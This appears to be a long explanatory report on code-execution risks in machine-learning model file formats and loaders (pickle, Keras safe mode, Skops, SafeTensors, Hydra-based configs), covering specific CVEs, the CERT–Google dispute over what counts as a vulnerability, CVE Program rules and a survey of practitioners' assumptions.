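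Hugging Face's software has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that controls whether Python files from a model's repository may run when someone loads the model. It is off by default. Cherny found that NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building and adapting language models, turned the setting on in several of its functions for importing models. Anyone who used those functions to import a model from Hugging Face would run whatever Python code the model's publisher had included, with no warning. Cherny reported this to NVIDIA on 10 September 2025. NVIDIA accepted the report in February 2026, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2025-33236, with a severity score of 7.8.

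Weights-only loading would not have stopped this attack, because the hostile code was in ordinary Python files and the weights beside it could have been harmless. An engineer who had checked only how NeMo loaded the weights would have found nothing wrong.

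## Does a data format make a model file safe?

Weights-only loading restricts what a pickle can do. Another approach is to give up pickle and save the model as data. According to Digregorio and colleagues, people often see data formats as more secure because such formats do not store executable code directly. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A JSON file contains only data, such as text, numbers and lists.
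2. Data cannot run.
3. Loading a model saved as JSON therefore cannot run an attacker's code.

JSON contains only data, but its text can encode a program. A Keras Lambda layer stores Python bytecode as text, and Keras's wrapper for PyTorch components stored a pickle as text.

Data cannot run by itself, but the framework has to turn it into a working model. A pickle is also only bytes until the pickle machine reads it. If an entry in a model file names a function and its arguments, and the framework fetches that function and calls it, the entry has the same effect as the GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions in a pickle. Keras's developers have had to repair safe mode several times for this reason, and Digregorio and colleagues found the same problem in Skops.

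### How Skops asks users to review a file

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 to help people share scikit-learn models. Version 0.3 added a way to save models without pickle. Skops's developers call their documentation page "Secure persistence with skops", though they put "more" in brackets before "securely" in the opening paragraph.

A `.skops` file is a zip archive containing a JSON description of the model as a tree of objects. Each entry names a class, the module it comes from, and the kind of loader that should rebuild it. Before loading a file, the user is supposed to review it:

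1. The user calls `get_untrusted_types`, which lists the types in the file that Skops does not trust by default.
2. The user decides whether each type is safe.
3. The user passes the approved names to `load`, which refuses the file if it needs anything else.

The documentation demonstrates this with a model that uses XGBoost. The list contains an internal scikit-learn function and two XGBoost classes. The developers say all three are safe, and their example passes the whole list to `load`. Further down the page, they warn against passing the list automatically and tell users to "only pass the types you really trust". An engineer who copies the example into a script will automatically approve every type in any file the script loads.

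Before version 0.10, Skops users could skip reviewing the list of types by setting `trusted=True`. The developers removed this option to encourage people to look at the list, though a type's name may not reveal whether it is harmless. They also say they do not audit the other machine learning libraries Skops supports, so users have to judge those themselves.

Skops cannot save arbitrary Python code, including a function that a developer writes to prepare the inputs and puts in a scikit-learn model. It can save a reference to an existing function, such as NumPy's square root. This prevents a file from carrying malicious bytecode, but the file could still refer to a dangerous function that already exists on the machine that loads it.

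### Three flaws in Skops

In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues reported three flaws in Skops. In two of them, the names the user approved did not match what Skops then used.

CVE-2025-54413 concerned methods, which are functions that belong to an object. A Skops file can record a method by describing the object and naming the method. The review covered the object's stated class and module, but not the method's name. Skops also didn't check that the object it had built matched the stated class. In the researchers' demonstration, the user had to approve only Python's integer type. Skops then followed the names in the file from a harmless scikit-learn object to Python's internals, where it could reach functions that run arbitrary code.

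Version 0.12.0 fixed this by requiring the stated class to match the real object and including the method's name in the list for the user to review. OSV's *CVE-2025-54413* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 8.7 out of 10. It gives the fixed version as 12.0.0, which must be a misprint because the newest release in Skops's changelog is 0.16.

CVE-2025-54412 was a simpler mismatch. Python's `operator` module contains function versions of symbols such as the plus sign, and also a function that calls any function it is given. For entries that used this module, Skops showed the user the module name and function name from the file, joined together. On loading, it ignored the module name and looked up the function in `operator`. The user could therefore approve a name that seemed to belong to scikit-learn while Skops loaded a function from `operator`. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54412* (2025) notes that the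 technique works with other functions in the module. Since version 0.12.0, Skops has required the stated module to be `operator`.

Being careful would not have protected a user from either flaw, because the list was wrong. Hugging Face's scanners, which did not support Skops files, labelled both demonstrations "Safe".

CVE-2025-54886 bypassed the review completely. Skops can produce a model card, a document describing a model, and may load the model to do so. If the file was a zip archive, Skops used its own loader with the usual checks. Otherwise, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-54886 Detail* (2025), it switched without warning to joblib, which reads pickles. Digregorio and colleagues point out that Skops chose the loader based on the file's contents, not its extension, so an attacker could give a pickle a name ending in `.skops`. Version 0.13.0 uses joblib only if the user sets `allow_pickle`.

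### Trusted types with harmful contents

Skops's developers have since fixed more flaws of this kind. Before version 0.15, a file containing a NumPy random number generator could make Skops call a function specified in the file, even though the review reported nothing untrusted. This flaw was more limited than the 2025 ones because the function had to come from NumPy's random module.

The same release fixed `skops update`, a command that converts old Skops files to the current version of the format. The command had trusted every type in the file, so a malicious file could run arbitrary code. HiddenLayer had named this command in a June 2024 report about the `trusted=True` shortcut. The developers removed the shortcut for users in version 0.10, but the command kept trusting every type for several more releases.

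Version 0.15 also removed two decision-tree types from the list that Skops trusts by default. A saved tree contains numbers that identify the next branching point. Skops checked that the object was a tree, but not that these numbers pointed to places inside it. If one of these numbers is false, scikit-learn can read memory outside the tree during a prediction and crash. Users now have to approve these types themselves, and the error message includes an explanation of the risk. They still have little basis for deciding, because a harmless tree and a malicious one have the same type name.

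Supporting old files makes Skops harder to secure. Each file records its format version, and Skops uses the matching loader. If the developers fixed a flaw only in the newest loader, an attacker could label a file as old so that Skops would open it with an unfixed loader. The developers' notes now require them to copy such fixes to every older loader.

An earlier version of the Skops documentation warned that the feature was "heavily under development" and might have security issues, and advised caution with files from untrusted sources. The current page describes the loader as "ready for production use" and says that its safety mechanisms prevent arbitrary code from running. But it also begins with stricter advice than before, to load Skops files only from trusted sources. The developers evidently still want users to have both a reviewed list and a reason to trust the file.

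Skops is still a real improvement on pickle. An attacker using a pickle file needs only to name a function, but one targeting a current version of Skops needs an undiscovered flaw, a permitted type that does something harmful, or a careless user.

### Formats that can express less

XGBoost's JSON format uses the same notation as Keras and Skops, but an XGBoost file can describe only the kinds of model built into the library, usually collections of decision trees, so it does not need to name a class or function. Digregorio and colleagues attribute the format's security to this fixed structure, and note that XGBoost's developers do not advertise it as a security feature. The fixed structure also means that a developer cannot add a new kind of step to the model. Some of the settings needed to resume training must be supplied separately.

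An ONNX model is a graph of operations from a predefined list, so a developer can combine them into many kinds of model but can't supply a Python function. TensorFlow's SavedModel is also a graph of operations, and it is dangerous because some of them read and write files. A format's safety therefore depends on which operations it allows. According to Digregorio and colleagues, ONNX's limited set makes arbitrary code execution unlikely, although developers can extend it through external libraries. Anyone who installs such a library to run a stranger's model has to trust the library's code as well.

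Scikit-learn's developers call ONNX the "most secure option" for saving their models. On the same page, they warn that an ONNX file can represent arbitrary computations and recommend running such models in a sandbox to guard against "computational and memory exploits". Both statements can be true because a graph that cannot open a file can still need more memory or computing time than the machine has, or exploit a bug in the program that runs it.

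SafeTensors is the most restricted of these formats. A file starts with a JSON header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the numbers come after it. The header can also hold a small dictionary of text notes about the model. SafeTensors cannot store layers or the connections between them, so users need to get the model's Python class and its settings from somewhere else.

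The rescaling step from the Lambda layer example, in which a model divides its inputs by 255, shows how much each format can express.

| Format | What a file can contain | How it could store "divide by 255" | What the loader has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Almost any Python object, and calls to any function | As the name of a function | Every name, and what each function does with its arguments |
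| Skops | Objects of trusted or approved types, and references to existing functions | As the name of a custom class that the user approves | Every type, method and function name, and the values inside trusted objects |
| ONNX | A graph of predefined operations | As a division operation and the number 255 | Each operation, its inputs, and its use of memory |
| XGBoost JSON | Decision trees or a linear model | Not as a separate step | Numbers, and the links between branching points |
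| SafeTensors | Arrays of numbers and some text | As the number 255, without an instruction to divide | Sizes and positions |

Kellas and colleagues write that a format's security "depends on the expressivity of its operations". The more operations a file can specify, the more the loader has to check. SafeTensors needs mostly arithmetic checks, such as whether a tensor's data fits inside the file, while the developers of Skops have to anticipate what a large collection of Python objects might do with values chosen by an attacker.

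### Errors in the program that reads the file

A model file can be unsafe even if its format cannot carry code, because the program that reads it may have bugs. The flaws in PyTorch's restricted pickle reader showed that a file can corrupt memory without calling a forbidden function, and the same could happen with a file that contains only numbers.

Hugging Face had the SafeTensors reader audited in 2023, together with the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, describe the results. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week on the library. They found no problems of high severity and three of medium severity:

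- The library did not check the tensors' positions against the total size of the data.
- Its calculation of a tensor's size could overflow, meaning that the result could be too large for the computer to store correctly.
- Its tests included too few deliberately malformed files.

The SafeTensors library lacked a size check, so it would accept a file with other data added to the end. An attacker could use this to make a file that was valid in two formats, such as SafeTensors and Keras. Two programs might then read different models from the same file, so a team could inspect one model and run the other.

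The auditors found a similar problem in the JSON header. JSON's rules do not specify what a program should do if the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such files, but other JSON readers typically accept them, so two programs could again read the same file differently. The auditors recommended replacing JSON with a custom binary header in the next version of the format.

Dahlgren and colleagues rated the library "strong" on memory safety and "weak" on arithmetic and input checking. It was written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, and contained no code that switches off those protections. They therefore expected malformed files to cause crashes or unreliable behaviour, not to give an attacker control.

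EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors, Trail of Bits, found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, and that the developers fixed a flaw that allowed files to be valid in two formats. The title is stronger than the audit supports, because Trail of Bits warned that its reviews are limited in time and that nobody should treat its findings as a complete list. Still, a week's search for flaws in a small library is better evidence of safety than most model loaders have.

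The auditors also found that a tool for converting PyTorch files to SafeTensors could run arbitrary code, presumably because it had to load the original pickle first. Skops's developers warn that their own conversion command carries the same risk. Converting a downloaded pickle to a safer format therefore exposes an engineer to the risk that the new format was supposed to remove.

### Settings stored beside the weights

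When a format cannot store a model's structure, developers have to put that information elsewhere, often in a settings file in the same download. The code that reads the settings can then recreate the security problem that the format avoided.

Palo Alto Networks found this in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo; Uni2TS, a forecasting library from Salesforce; and FlexTok, an image library from researchers at Apple and a Swiss university. All three passed settings from the model to Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta. Hydra has a function that takes a class name and arguments and builds an object of that class. The libraries' developers used it only for their own classes and seem to have overlooked that it accepts the name of any function and calls it.

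Uni2TS works only with SafeTensors files, but an attacker could leave those untouched and edit the settings file next to them. FlexTok could also read its settings from the text dictionary inside the SafeTensors header, so an attacker could put everything needed to run code in a single valid SafeTensors file. The SafeTensors reader worked as intended and only returned text, but FlexTok then treated that text as a function to call.

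Palo Alto Networks reported the flaws to the developers in April 2025, and all of them added allowlists. NVIDIA fixed its flaw (CVE-2025-23304) in NeMo 2.3.2, and Salesforce fixed its own (CVE-2026-22584) on 31 July 2025. NeMo checks the name in the settings, but a name that starts with "nemo" can still lead to an operating-system function if one of NeMo's modules has imported it, so NeMo also fetches the object and checks where it comes from. Skops's developers made much the same correction when they began comparing the stated class with the real one.

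By December 2025 Palo Alto Networks had found no attacks that used these flaws. But attackers have many potential targets. The company counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on, and almost 50 of them use Hydra in some way.

Hugging Face's own libraries have had related problems. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model's settings file run code even when the user had set `trust_remote_code=False`. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports three flaws, published in July 2026, that bypassed the same setting in Diffusers, a library for models that generate images.

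Two less serious flaws also came from files or code around the weights. Diffusers can load a model whose weights are split among several SafeTensors files, which it finds through a JSON index. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-64045 · Hugging Face · Diffusers* (2026) describes how a false path in the index could make versions before 0.39.1 read SafeTensors files outside the model's folder, and rates the severity 4.3. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), some versions of Transformers saved a model's Python files to disk before asking the user for permission to run them. Saving the files does not run them, but a user who refused would reasonably expect not to have them.

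MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* shows how developers can come to see "no pickle" as too narrow a test. MLflow, a tool for tracking and deploying models, used to have a setting that refused only models saved with pickle or its variant cloudpickle. Version 3.18.0 replaced this with a setting that refuses any model that supplies its own code to run. The new setting also covers models that come with Python files and some whose settings name classes to build. It is off by default to stay compatible with existing models.

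PyTorch's `.pt2` format, one of those MLflow recommends as pickle-free, contains parts that PyTorch loads as ordinary pickles, with weights-only loading turned off. When the new setting is on, MLflow checks before loading that PyTorch's restricted reader would accept every part. This check requires PyTorch 2.10 or later because earlier versions of the reader have known flaws.

### The cost of restricting what a file can express

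Kellas and colleagues measured how often PyTorch's restrictions block existing models. They were able to analyze 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickles. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one model needed a class or function that weights-only loading refuses by default. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month.

Some library developers respond by turning the protection off for everyone. Flair, a library for analyzing text, did this so that its models would keep loading. Kellas and colleagues found one popular Flair model harmless, but to be sure they had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code, which few engineers would do before each download.

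PickleBall, their own loader, is meant to work without a fixed list or a decision by the user. It analyzes a library's source code to determine which classes and functions the library's models need, then blocks everything else. In a test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. An attacker could still try to misuse the functions it allows, and would have more options if the library's models need many functions.

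## When is a documented danger a vulnerability?

On 10 January 2024, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT) notified Google that old versions of Keras could run arbitrary code from a Lambda layer. Google thought that TensorFlow's security policy already covered this behavior and that it was "therefore not a vulnerability". CERT published a warning anyway on 16 April, as CVE-2024-3660. It wanted to make the problem "actionable for users", who could update to Keras 2.13, which enables safe mode by default.

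The notice lists Google as "Not Affected" and also tells people who use Google's software to upgrade it. Google and CERT agreed about what Keras did when it loaded such a file, but not about whether to call it a vulnerability. The classification affects users because many update tools act only on flaws that have a CVE.

### Google's argument

CERT's notice gives Google's position in one sentence. TensorFlow's policy fills in some of the reasoning, and so do messages that Google's security team sent to Digregorio and colleagues in 2025 about later flaws in Keras. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

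1. A model is a program.
2. No loader can make a hostile program safe.
3. The documentation tells users to treat models as programs.
4. A vulnerability is a broken promise about security.
5. Nobody promised that an untrusted model would be harmless, so a model that runs hostile code does not reveal a vulnerability.

One could object that a model doesn't have to be a program in any dangerous sense. Dividing inputs by 255 is simple arithmetic that doesn't require access to the operating system, and XGBoost's JSON format is useful without such access. Keras's developers chose to let model files contain Python. Google could reply that by 2024 people had models that depended on this choice, and that a warning has to describe the format as it is. That seems right, but then the premise that models are programs is a fact about Keras and TensorFlow, and their developers could change it.

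Web browsers are a well-known counterexample to the claim about loaders. They run strangers' programs on almost every page, and browser makers, including Google, treat an escape from the browser's sandbox as a vulnerability. But browser makers designed their sandboxes to contain such programs, while Python code can normally do whatever its user can do. Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible", and the series of repairs to safe mode gives that view some support. Still, a loader that can't run a program safely can refuse to load it. Keras 2.13 refused saved lambdas in `.keras` files, and CERT wanted users to upgrade for that reason.

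It is also doubtful that the documentation covered the case. Google pointed to TensorFlow's policy, but the flaw was in Keras. The policy applies to other repositories "in the TensorFlow organization", meaning TensorFlow's GitHub account, and Keras's source code is in a separate account. The same sentence mentions "the entirety of the TensorFlow ecosystem", which could include Keras, and many people used Keras as part of TensorFlow. But Keras's own policy had no heading for untrusted models, and the Keras 2 warning about saved lambdas presented them as a portability problem. An engineer who looked up the Lambda layer could easily have missed the statement Google relied on.

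The premise about broken promises matters most. If it were true without qualification, developers could stop any flaw from counting as a vulnerability by adding a sentence to their security policy. But if written policies were ignored, every powerful feature would be a vulnerability, including functions designed to run commands. Written policies also help researchers predict which reports developers will accept. It makes sense to give documentation some weight without letting it settle every case.

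### CERT's argument

CERT distinguishes an explicit security policy, which developers write down, from an implicit one, which users assume. It says users may expect a trusted library to run only the code that came with it, and a model to only compute predictions and not, for example, contact a network. CERT argues that framework developers should make their software and written policies match these assumptions "to the degree possible".

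CERT gave little evidence that users think this way. It wrote that "it is not clear" that everyone in the fast-growing community of model users understands the risk, and it described their trust in a loaded model as incorrect. Some evidence came later from the person who reported that Keras ignored safe mode for HDF5 files. In OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the reporter describes asking several colleagues, all cybersecurity researchers, what they would expect when loading such a file with `safe_mode=True`. None expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The sample was small and the question slightly different, but most users probably know less than these experts.

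A more basic objection is that a user's mistaken belief does not bind a developer. Someone who believes that every email attachment is harmless has not found a flaw in their email program. An expectation needs further support before it can count as a policy, and the developers' own conduct can provide it. Keras's developers had started to refuse saved lambdas by default in 2023, before CERT contacted Google, so they evidently thought it reasonable for users to want a model file that doesn't contain its own code. This is probably the best argument for CERT's position, but CERT hardly uses it in its notice.

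Meeting users' expectations also takes work. CERT suggests that developers who want to let models contain code could forbid certain language features, allow only a safe subset of the language, or run the code in a sandbox. Forbidding features is unreliable, since several of the later attacks on safe mode used functions that were already on the victim's machine. A sandbox would be stronger, but the framework's developers would have to make it work on many kinds of computers and still give the model access to the graphics chips it needs. TensorFlow's developers leave sandboxing to users.

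CERT's practical reason for publishing a CVE was that people would then upgrade. That reason alone can't justify the decision, because a CVE might be useful even if it describes something that isn't a vulnerability. CERT therefore also needs the argument about implicit policy.

### How the CVE Program's rules treat the question

Google is one of the CVE Numbering Authorities, the organizations that may assign CVE numbers. Their current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules' definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", so it covers both CERT's standard and Google's.

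The CVE Program's older *CVE Counting Rules* also allowed more than one approach. One test concerned negative effects such as code execution, and a hostile Lambda layer would easily pass it. Another was whether a mistake in the software violated "the security policy of the system", which doesn't specify whose policy counts.

The 2026 rules do not apply retroactively to CVE-2024-3660, but they indicate how a similar case would be decided now. Some favour Google's position. A numbering authority may decide that a default setting is not a vulnerability if it is "consistently well-documented and widely-known". It should normally also not treat well-documented changes that users make themselves, such as turning safe mode off, as vulnerabilities.

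Other rules support CERT's view. Authorities should count default settings as vulnerabilities if they lead to surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. They may also count something as a vulnerability because attitudes have changed, and the rules give unencrypted network protocols as an example. If an authority still can't decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number. It must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules name machine learning as an example.

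For the old Lambda layers, Google could argue that the default was well documented. It would have more trouble showing that the danger was widely known, and the rule requires both. Even if Google showed both, the rule would only permit an authority to leave the flaw out, so CERT could still have assigned a number.

The maker of a product usually gets the first chance to assign a CVE, but it has no veto. If a flaw is already public and the maker declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another authority to assign the CVE. For a flaw that is not yet public, someone who disagrees with the maker has to go through a dispute procedure. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a case in which a vendor and another authority disagreed about whether a report described a vulnerability, and the other authority eventually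 published the CVE record.

The rules direct authorities to agree when a maker decides that its product has a vulnerability, but include no matching instruction for when a maker decides that it doesn't.

### Google and the Keras team disagree about safe mode

Google treated the first attacks on safe mode as vulnerabilities. It assigned CVE-2025-1550, which covers the use of functions from outside Keras, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) lists Google as the provider of the record on Keras's download function. This was compatible with Google's position in 2024, because Keras now had an option that was supposed to provide protection, and an attack that got past it could count as a failure of that protection.

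Google's security team then changed its mind. When Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras ignored safe mode for HDF5 files, the team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told them that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", because it did not consider the option reliable enough. The team said its panel had reached this view while considering their previous report, on functions inside Keras. It also advised them not to rely on safe mode for that level of protection and conceded that "safe mode" was "maybe a poor name".

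If a vulnerability is a broken promise, a team that withdraws the promise has fewer vulnerabilities to fix. But Google's security team stated its new view in private messages, while Keras's reference page kept its definition of safe mode, so users who relied on that page could not know that the view had changed. The researchers later published the messages in their paper, but most people who call `load_model` will never read it.

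The security team also said that it did not speak for the Keras team, which "might see it differently". Keras's maintainers accepted the report and extended safe mode to HDF5 files. The flaw became CVE-2025-9905, which Google assigned, according to Digregorio and colleagues. Google thus issued a CVE for a flaw that its own security team had declined to fix. It probably did so because the Keras team, as the maker of the software, had decided that the flaw was a vulnerability, and numbering authorities are supposed to respect such decisions.

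CVE-2025-9905 is a harder case for Google's 2024 argument than CVE-2024-3660 was. Keras had documented the behaviour, stating on its reference page that safe mode applied only to `.keras` files. The reporter conceded in the OSV entry that the behaviour was "somehow intentional" but argued that silently ignoring a security setting gave users a false sense of security. The Keras team evidently agreed that documentation was not enough.

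Under another of the 2026 rules, getting past an "inherently imperfect" protection should not normally count as a vulnerability. This rule could have helped Google, whose description of safe mode as unreliable fits it quite well. But the rule has an exception for specific flaws in how developers implemented the protection. Keras accepted the user's setting and then failed to pass it on, which looks like such a flaw. The exception would probably also cover most of the other safe mode flaws, since the Keras team was able to fix them one by one.

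Since that disagreement, neither Google's security team nor the Keras team seems to have stated publicly whether safe mode is a security boundary. The Keras team has kept fixing ways around it, and public records still describe them as vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), on Keras layers that load a SavedModel, describes an attack that "bypasses the security guarantees of `safe_mode`". Google's security team had said the previous year that users should not rely on such guarantees.

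### Four cases under both standards

The table applies the two standards to four kinds of flaw. The second column covers what the developers had written, and the third the assumptions CERT described.

| Case | Did it break a written promise? | Did it violate users' likely expectations? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda layers before safe mode (CVE-2024-3660) | No, if TensorFlow's policy covers Keras | Yes, the file brought its own code | CERT published a CVE; Google disagreed |
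| Safe mode silently ignored for HDF5 files (CVE-2025-9905) | No, the reference page limited the option to `.keras` files | Yes, the user had asked for protection | Google's security team declined to fix it; Keras fixed it; Google assigned a CVE |
| TorchScript files that ran code despite weights-only loading (CVE-2025-32434) | Yes, if "secure to our knowledge" is a promise | Yes | PyTorch fixed it, and it has a CVE |
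| Memory corruption in TensorFlow that only a malicious model can trigger | No, the policy excludes it | Yes, a model should only predict | TensorFlow's developers do not treat it as a vulnerability |

The standards agree only about the TorchScript flaw. In the HDF5 case, the outcome followed users' expectations even though the documentation was accurate.

There is a good argument for TensorFlow's exclusion of memory corruption. Someone who controls a SavedModel can already read and write files with ordinary operations, so a bug that lets them corrupt memory gives them little they didn't already have. Under the CVE rules, an increase in an attacker's access is a security impact, and here there may be no increase. That is presumably why TensorFlow's developers accept such bugs as vulnerabilities only if an attacker can exploit them through a harmless model.

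The argument is weaker when somebody has already restricted which operations a model may use. Suppose a company accepts SavedModels from customers and rejects any graph with an operation that reads or writes files. A memory bug in one of the remaining operations could then give a customer the file access that the company had blocked. TensorFlow's policy makes no exception for this case, although the company could also use a sandbox, as the policy advises.

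PyTorch has treated a similar problem differently. The memory corruption in CVE-2026-24747 also needed a malicious file, but the file worked even with weights-only loading, which is supposed to prevent files from running code, so the bug gave the attacker something new. Whether memory corruption matters therefore depends on what the framework already allows a malicious file to do.

TensorFlow and Keras also differ on crashes. TensorFlow's developers don't count them as vulnerabilities, because models can use up resources in many ways and operators can limit the damage. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* includes the flaw in Keras's tool for editing model files. In its example, a file of a few hundred kilobytes declares an array of 50 million by 50 million numbers, which would take about 10 petabytes of memory at four bytes per number. It would be hard to guess from TensorFlow's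 policy that a similar problem in Keras would get an advisory.

### Disputed records for NumPy, scikit-learn and joblib

An entry in the CVE catalogue can record such a disagreement with the tag "disputed" and a short explanation. The CVE Program's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older guide, accepts that people define vulnerabilities differently and that one person's vulnerability may be "another person's intended functionality". Three Python libraries that use pickle have disputed entries.

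The oldest of the three concerns NumPy. NVD's *CVE-2019-6446* describes how NumPy's loading function could run code from a hostile file because it used pickle. Third parties disputed the entry, arguing that people might legitimately load pickled objects from sources they trust. A note in Debian's *CVE-2019-6446* adds that, according to NumPy's developers, the function "works as intended and is documented". Google said nearly the same about Keras five years later.

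NumPy's developers turned pickle loading off by default in version 1.16.3. OpenCVE's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) now limits the flaw to versions before that release, though the entry is still disputed. Keras similarly made safe mode its default, and PyTorch did the same with weights-only loading. In all three cases, the developers eventually changed a default that had remained dangerous despite the documentation.

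For scikit-learn, OSV's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020) describes a hostile file that runs commands when a user opens it with `joblib.load`. The entry has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Third parties dispute the entry because the function "is documented as unsafe" and using it securely is the user's responsibility. The official record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2020-13092*, links to the page where scikit-learn's developers warn about this.

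The dispute over scikit-learn seems better founded than Google's over Keras. The warning was in scikit-learn's own guide to saving models, where a user would look for it, and the function had no protective option that failed. Also, under the current CVE rules, if a function can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely should get its own CVE. Using `joblib.load` only on one's own files is presumably secure, so a CVE would belong to a program that uses it on strangers' files.

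In the third case the maker of the software disputed the entry. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-34997* (2024), joblib's developers say that the component in question only reads cached content that the user already trusts. Organizations that use the catalogue have drawn quite different conclusions from this one record:

- Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-34997* (2024) gives a score of 7.5 but lists six Ubuntu releases as not affected.
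- Debian's *CVE-2024-34997* lists joblib as vulnerable in every release it covers.
- Red Hat's *CVE-2024-34997* rates the impact as moderate, because no Red Hat product ships the package directly, and notes that pickle is known to be insecure.
- Rapid7's *Debian* (2024) gives the Debian package a severity of 9 out of 10 and reports that there is no fix.

An engineer who runs Debian may therefore get a severe warning that no update will clear, while a colleague with the same library on Ubuntu gets none. The entry includes an explanation of the dispute, but a tool that sorts by score will probably still put the warning near the top of the list.

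Few CVE records are disputed, and most disputed records are not withdrawn. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted them in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of about 40,000 records for 2025, 120 were disputed at the time of the count, and the program had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute. In 2024 it withdrew 82 after disputes and left 105 disputed. Beardsley reads the tag as a sign that people disagree about a record, which he considers acceptable.

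### What is at stake in practice

Developers have good reasons not to want a CVE for every documented danger. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, argues that security teams all over the world have to look into each CVE, patch their software and install updates. The people who publish the CVE don't have to do this work, so he thinks they should avoid raising the alarm over problems that are only theoretical.

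Reports also take time to handle. The website huntr pays researchers for finding flaws, and its page *keras-team / keras* lists reports about Keras from spring 2026. One is about Keras running saved bytecode from untrusted models, which Keras's developers have documented for years. Another appears twice under the same title, a day apart, and one is called "test". All of these are marked "self closed", presumably because the people who sent them withdrew them. A clear policy can discourage some of these reports, which is an argument for Google's standard even if one disagrees with how Google applied it.

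But when developers fix a problem without a CVE, many users never find out. Digregorio and colleagues found an example in Keras. Its loader could read weights from `.npz` files, a NumPy format, with pickle loading turned on. Someone reported this through huntr in February 2024, and the report appears to have been rejected. In January 2025 François Chollet, the creator of Keras, changed the loader to stop accepting pickles in these files. The fix had no advisory or CVE, so scanners could not alert people who still used an older version.

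CVE-2024-3660 did reach security tools. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3660* (2024) is dated the day of CERT's warning, and GitLab's scanner can use it to flag projects with an old version of Keras. According to Wiz's *CVE-2024-3660*, CISA gave the flaw a score of 9.8. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-369* (2026) shows that the database of flaws in Python packages added it only in June 2026, more than two years after the warning. Neither GitLab's description nor OSV's mentions Google's objection.

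But those tools can only check a version number. The warning disappears once an engineer upgrades to Keras 2.13, although that version still runs saved lambdas from HDF5 files. The later CVE for that gap covers only Keras 3. An engineer relying on the scanner could easily have thought the problem with Lambda layers was solved.

According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), CISA warned US government agencies in guidance updated in August 2026 that the CVE Program is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities, and said they should also fix flaws missing from it. For model files, someone has to read the frameworks' documentation to find such flaws.

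## What engineers believe about model files

Engineers who think a model file is harmless have little reason to read a framework's security documentation. CERT had little evidence of what users assume when it argued that their assumptions amount to an implicit security policy. Researchers have since surveyed engineers and examined their forum posts and code. The table lists four assumptions that can lead an engineer to skip a precaution.

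| Assumption | What is true about it | The exposure it creates |
|---|---|---|
| A model is only numbers | Weights are numbers, and some formats store little else | An engineer loads a stranger's file just to look at it, and the file runs code |
| A trusted library makes any file safe | The official copy of a library is probably not malicious | The library follows instructions in a malicious file, as TensorFlow Probability did with DistributionLambda |
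| An option with "safe" in its name covers every format | Keras's safe mode refuses saved Lambda code in `.keras` files | Before Keras 3.11.3, an `.h5` file could run code with safe mode on |
| The installed version has the fixes | New releases usually fix the flaws known at the time | An old release accepts the same line of code but lacks the protection |

### A survey of 53 practitioners

The most direct evidence comes from an anonymous survey of 14 multiple-choice questions by Digregorio and colleagues. They recruited machine learning practitioners through social media and by contacting people in universities and companies. They did not tell respondents that the study was about security, because they wanted to learn which concerns people would raise unprompted.

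The questionnaire drew 62 responses, and the researchers analyzed the 53 from people who had experience loading or sharing models. Of these respondents, 33 gave machine learning or AI as their main field, nine gave cybersecurity, and 11 worked in related fields such as data science and robotics. On average, they rated their own machine learning expertise at 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Each respondent saw four short Python scripts that load a shared model. Two used Keras and differed only in whether safe mode was on. The other two used PyTorch, one with weights-only loading on and one with it off. For the PyTorch script with weights-only loading on, the researchers explained that the user would have to supply the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code.

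Respondents rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10. They gave reasons for any discomfort in their own words or from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and cybersecurity risks.

| Script | Average comfort | Respondents worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 (83.0%) |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 (15.1%) |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading off | 5.9 | 28 (52.8%) |
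| PyTorch, weights-only loading on | 7.0 | 13 (24.5%) |

The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences in comfort could be due to chance. The test ranks the changes in people's ratings by size and compares the increases with the decreases. For Keras, the p-value was 3.14 × 10⁻⁹. If safe mode had made no difference to people's comfort, a result at least this lopsided would occur about three times in a billion. The effect size was 0.87, where 1 is the maximum. The PyTorch result was weaker but still significant, with a p-value of 0.0054 and an effect size of 0.42.

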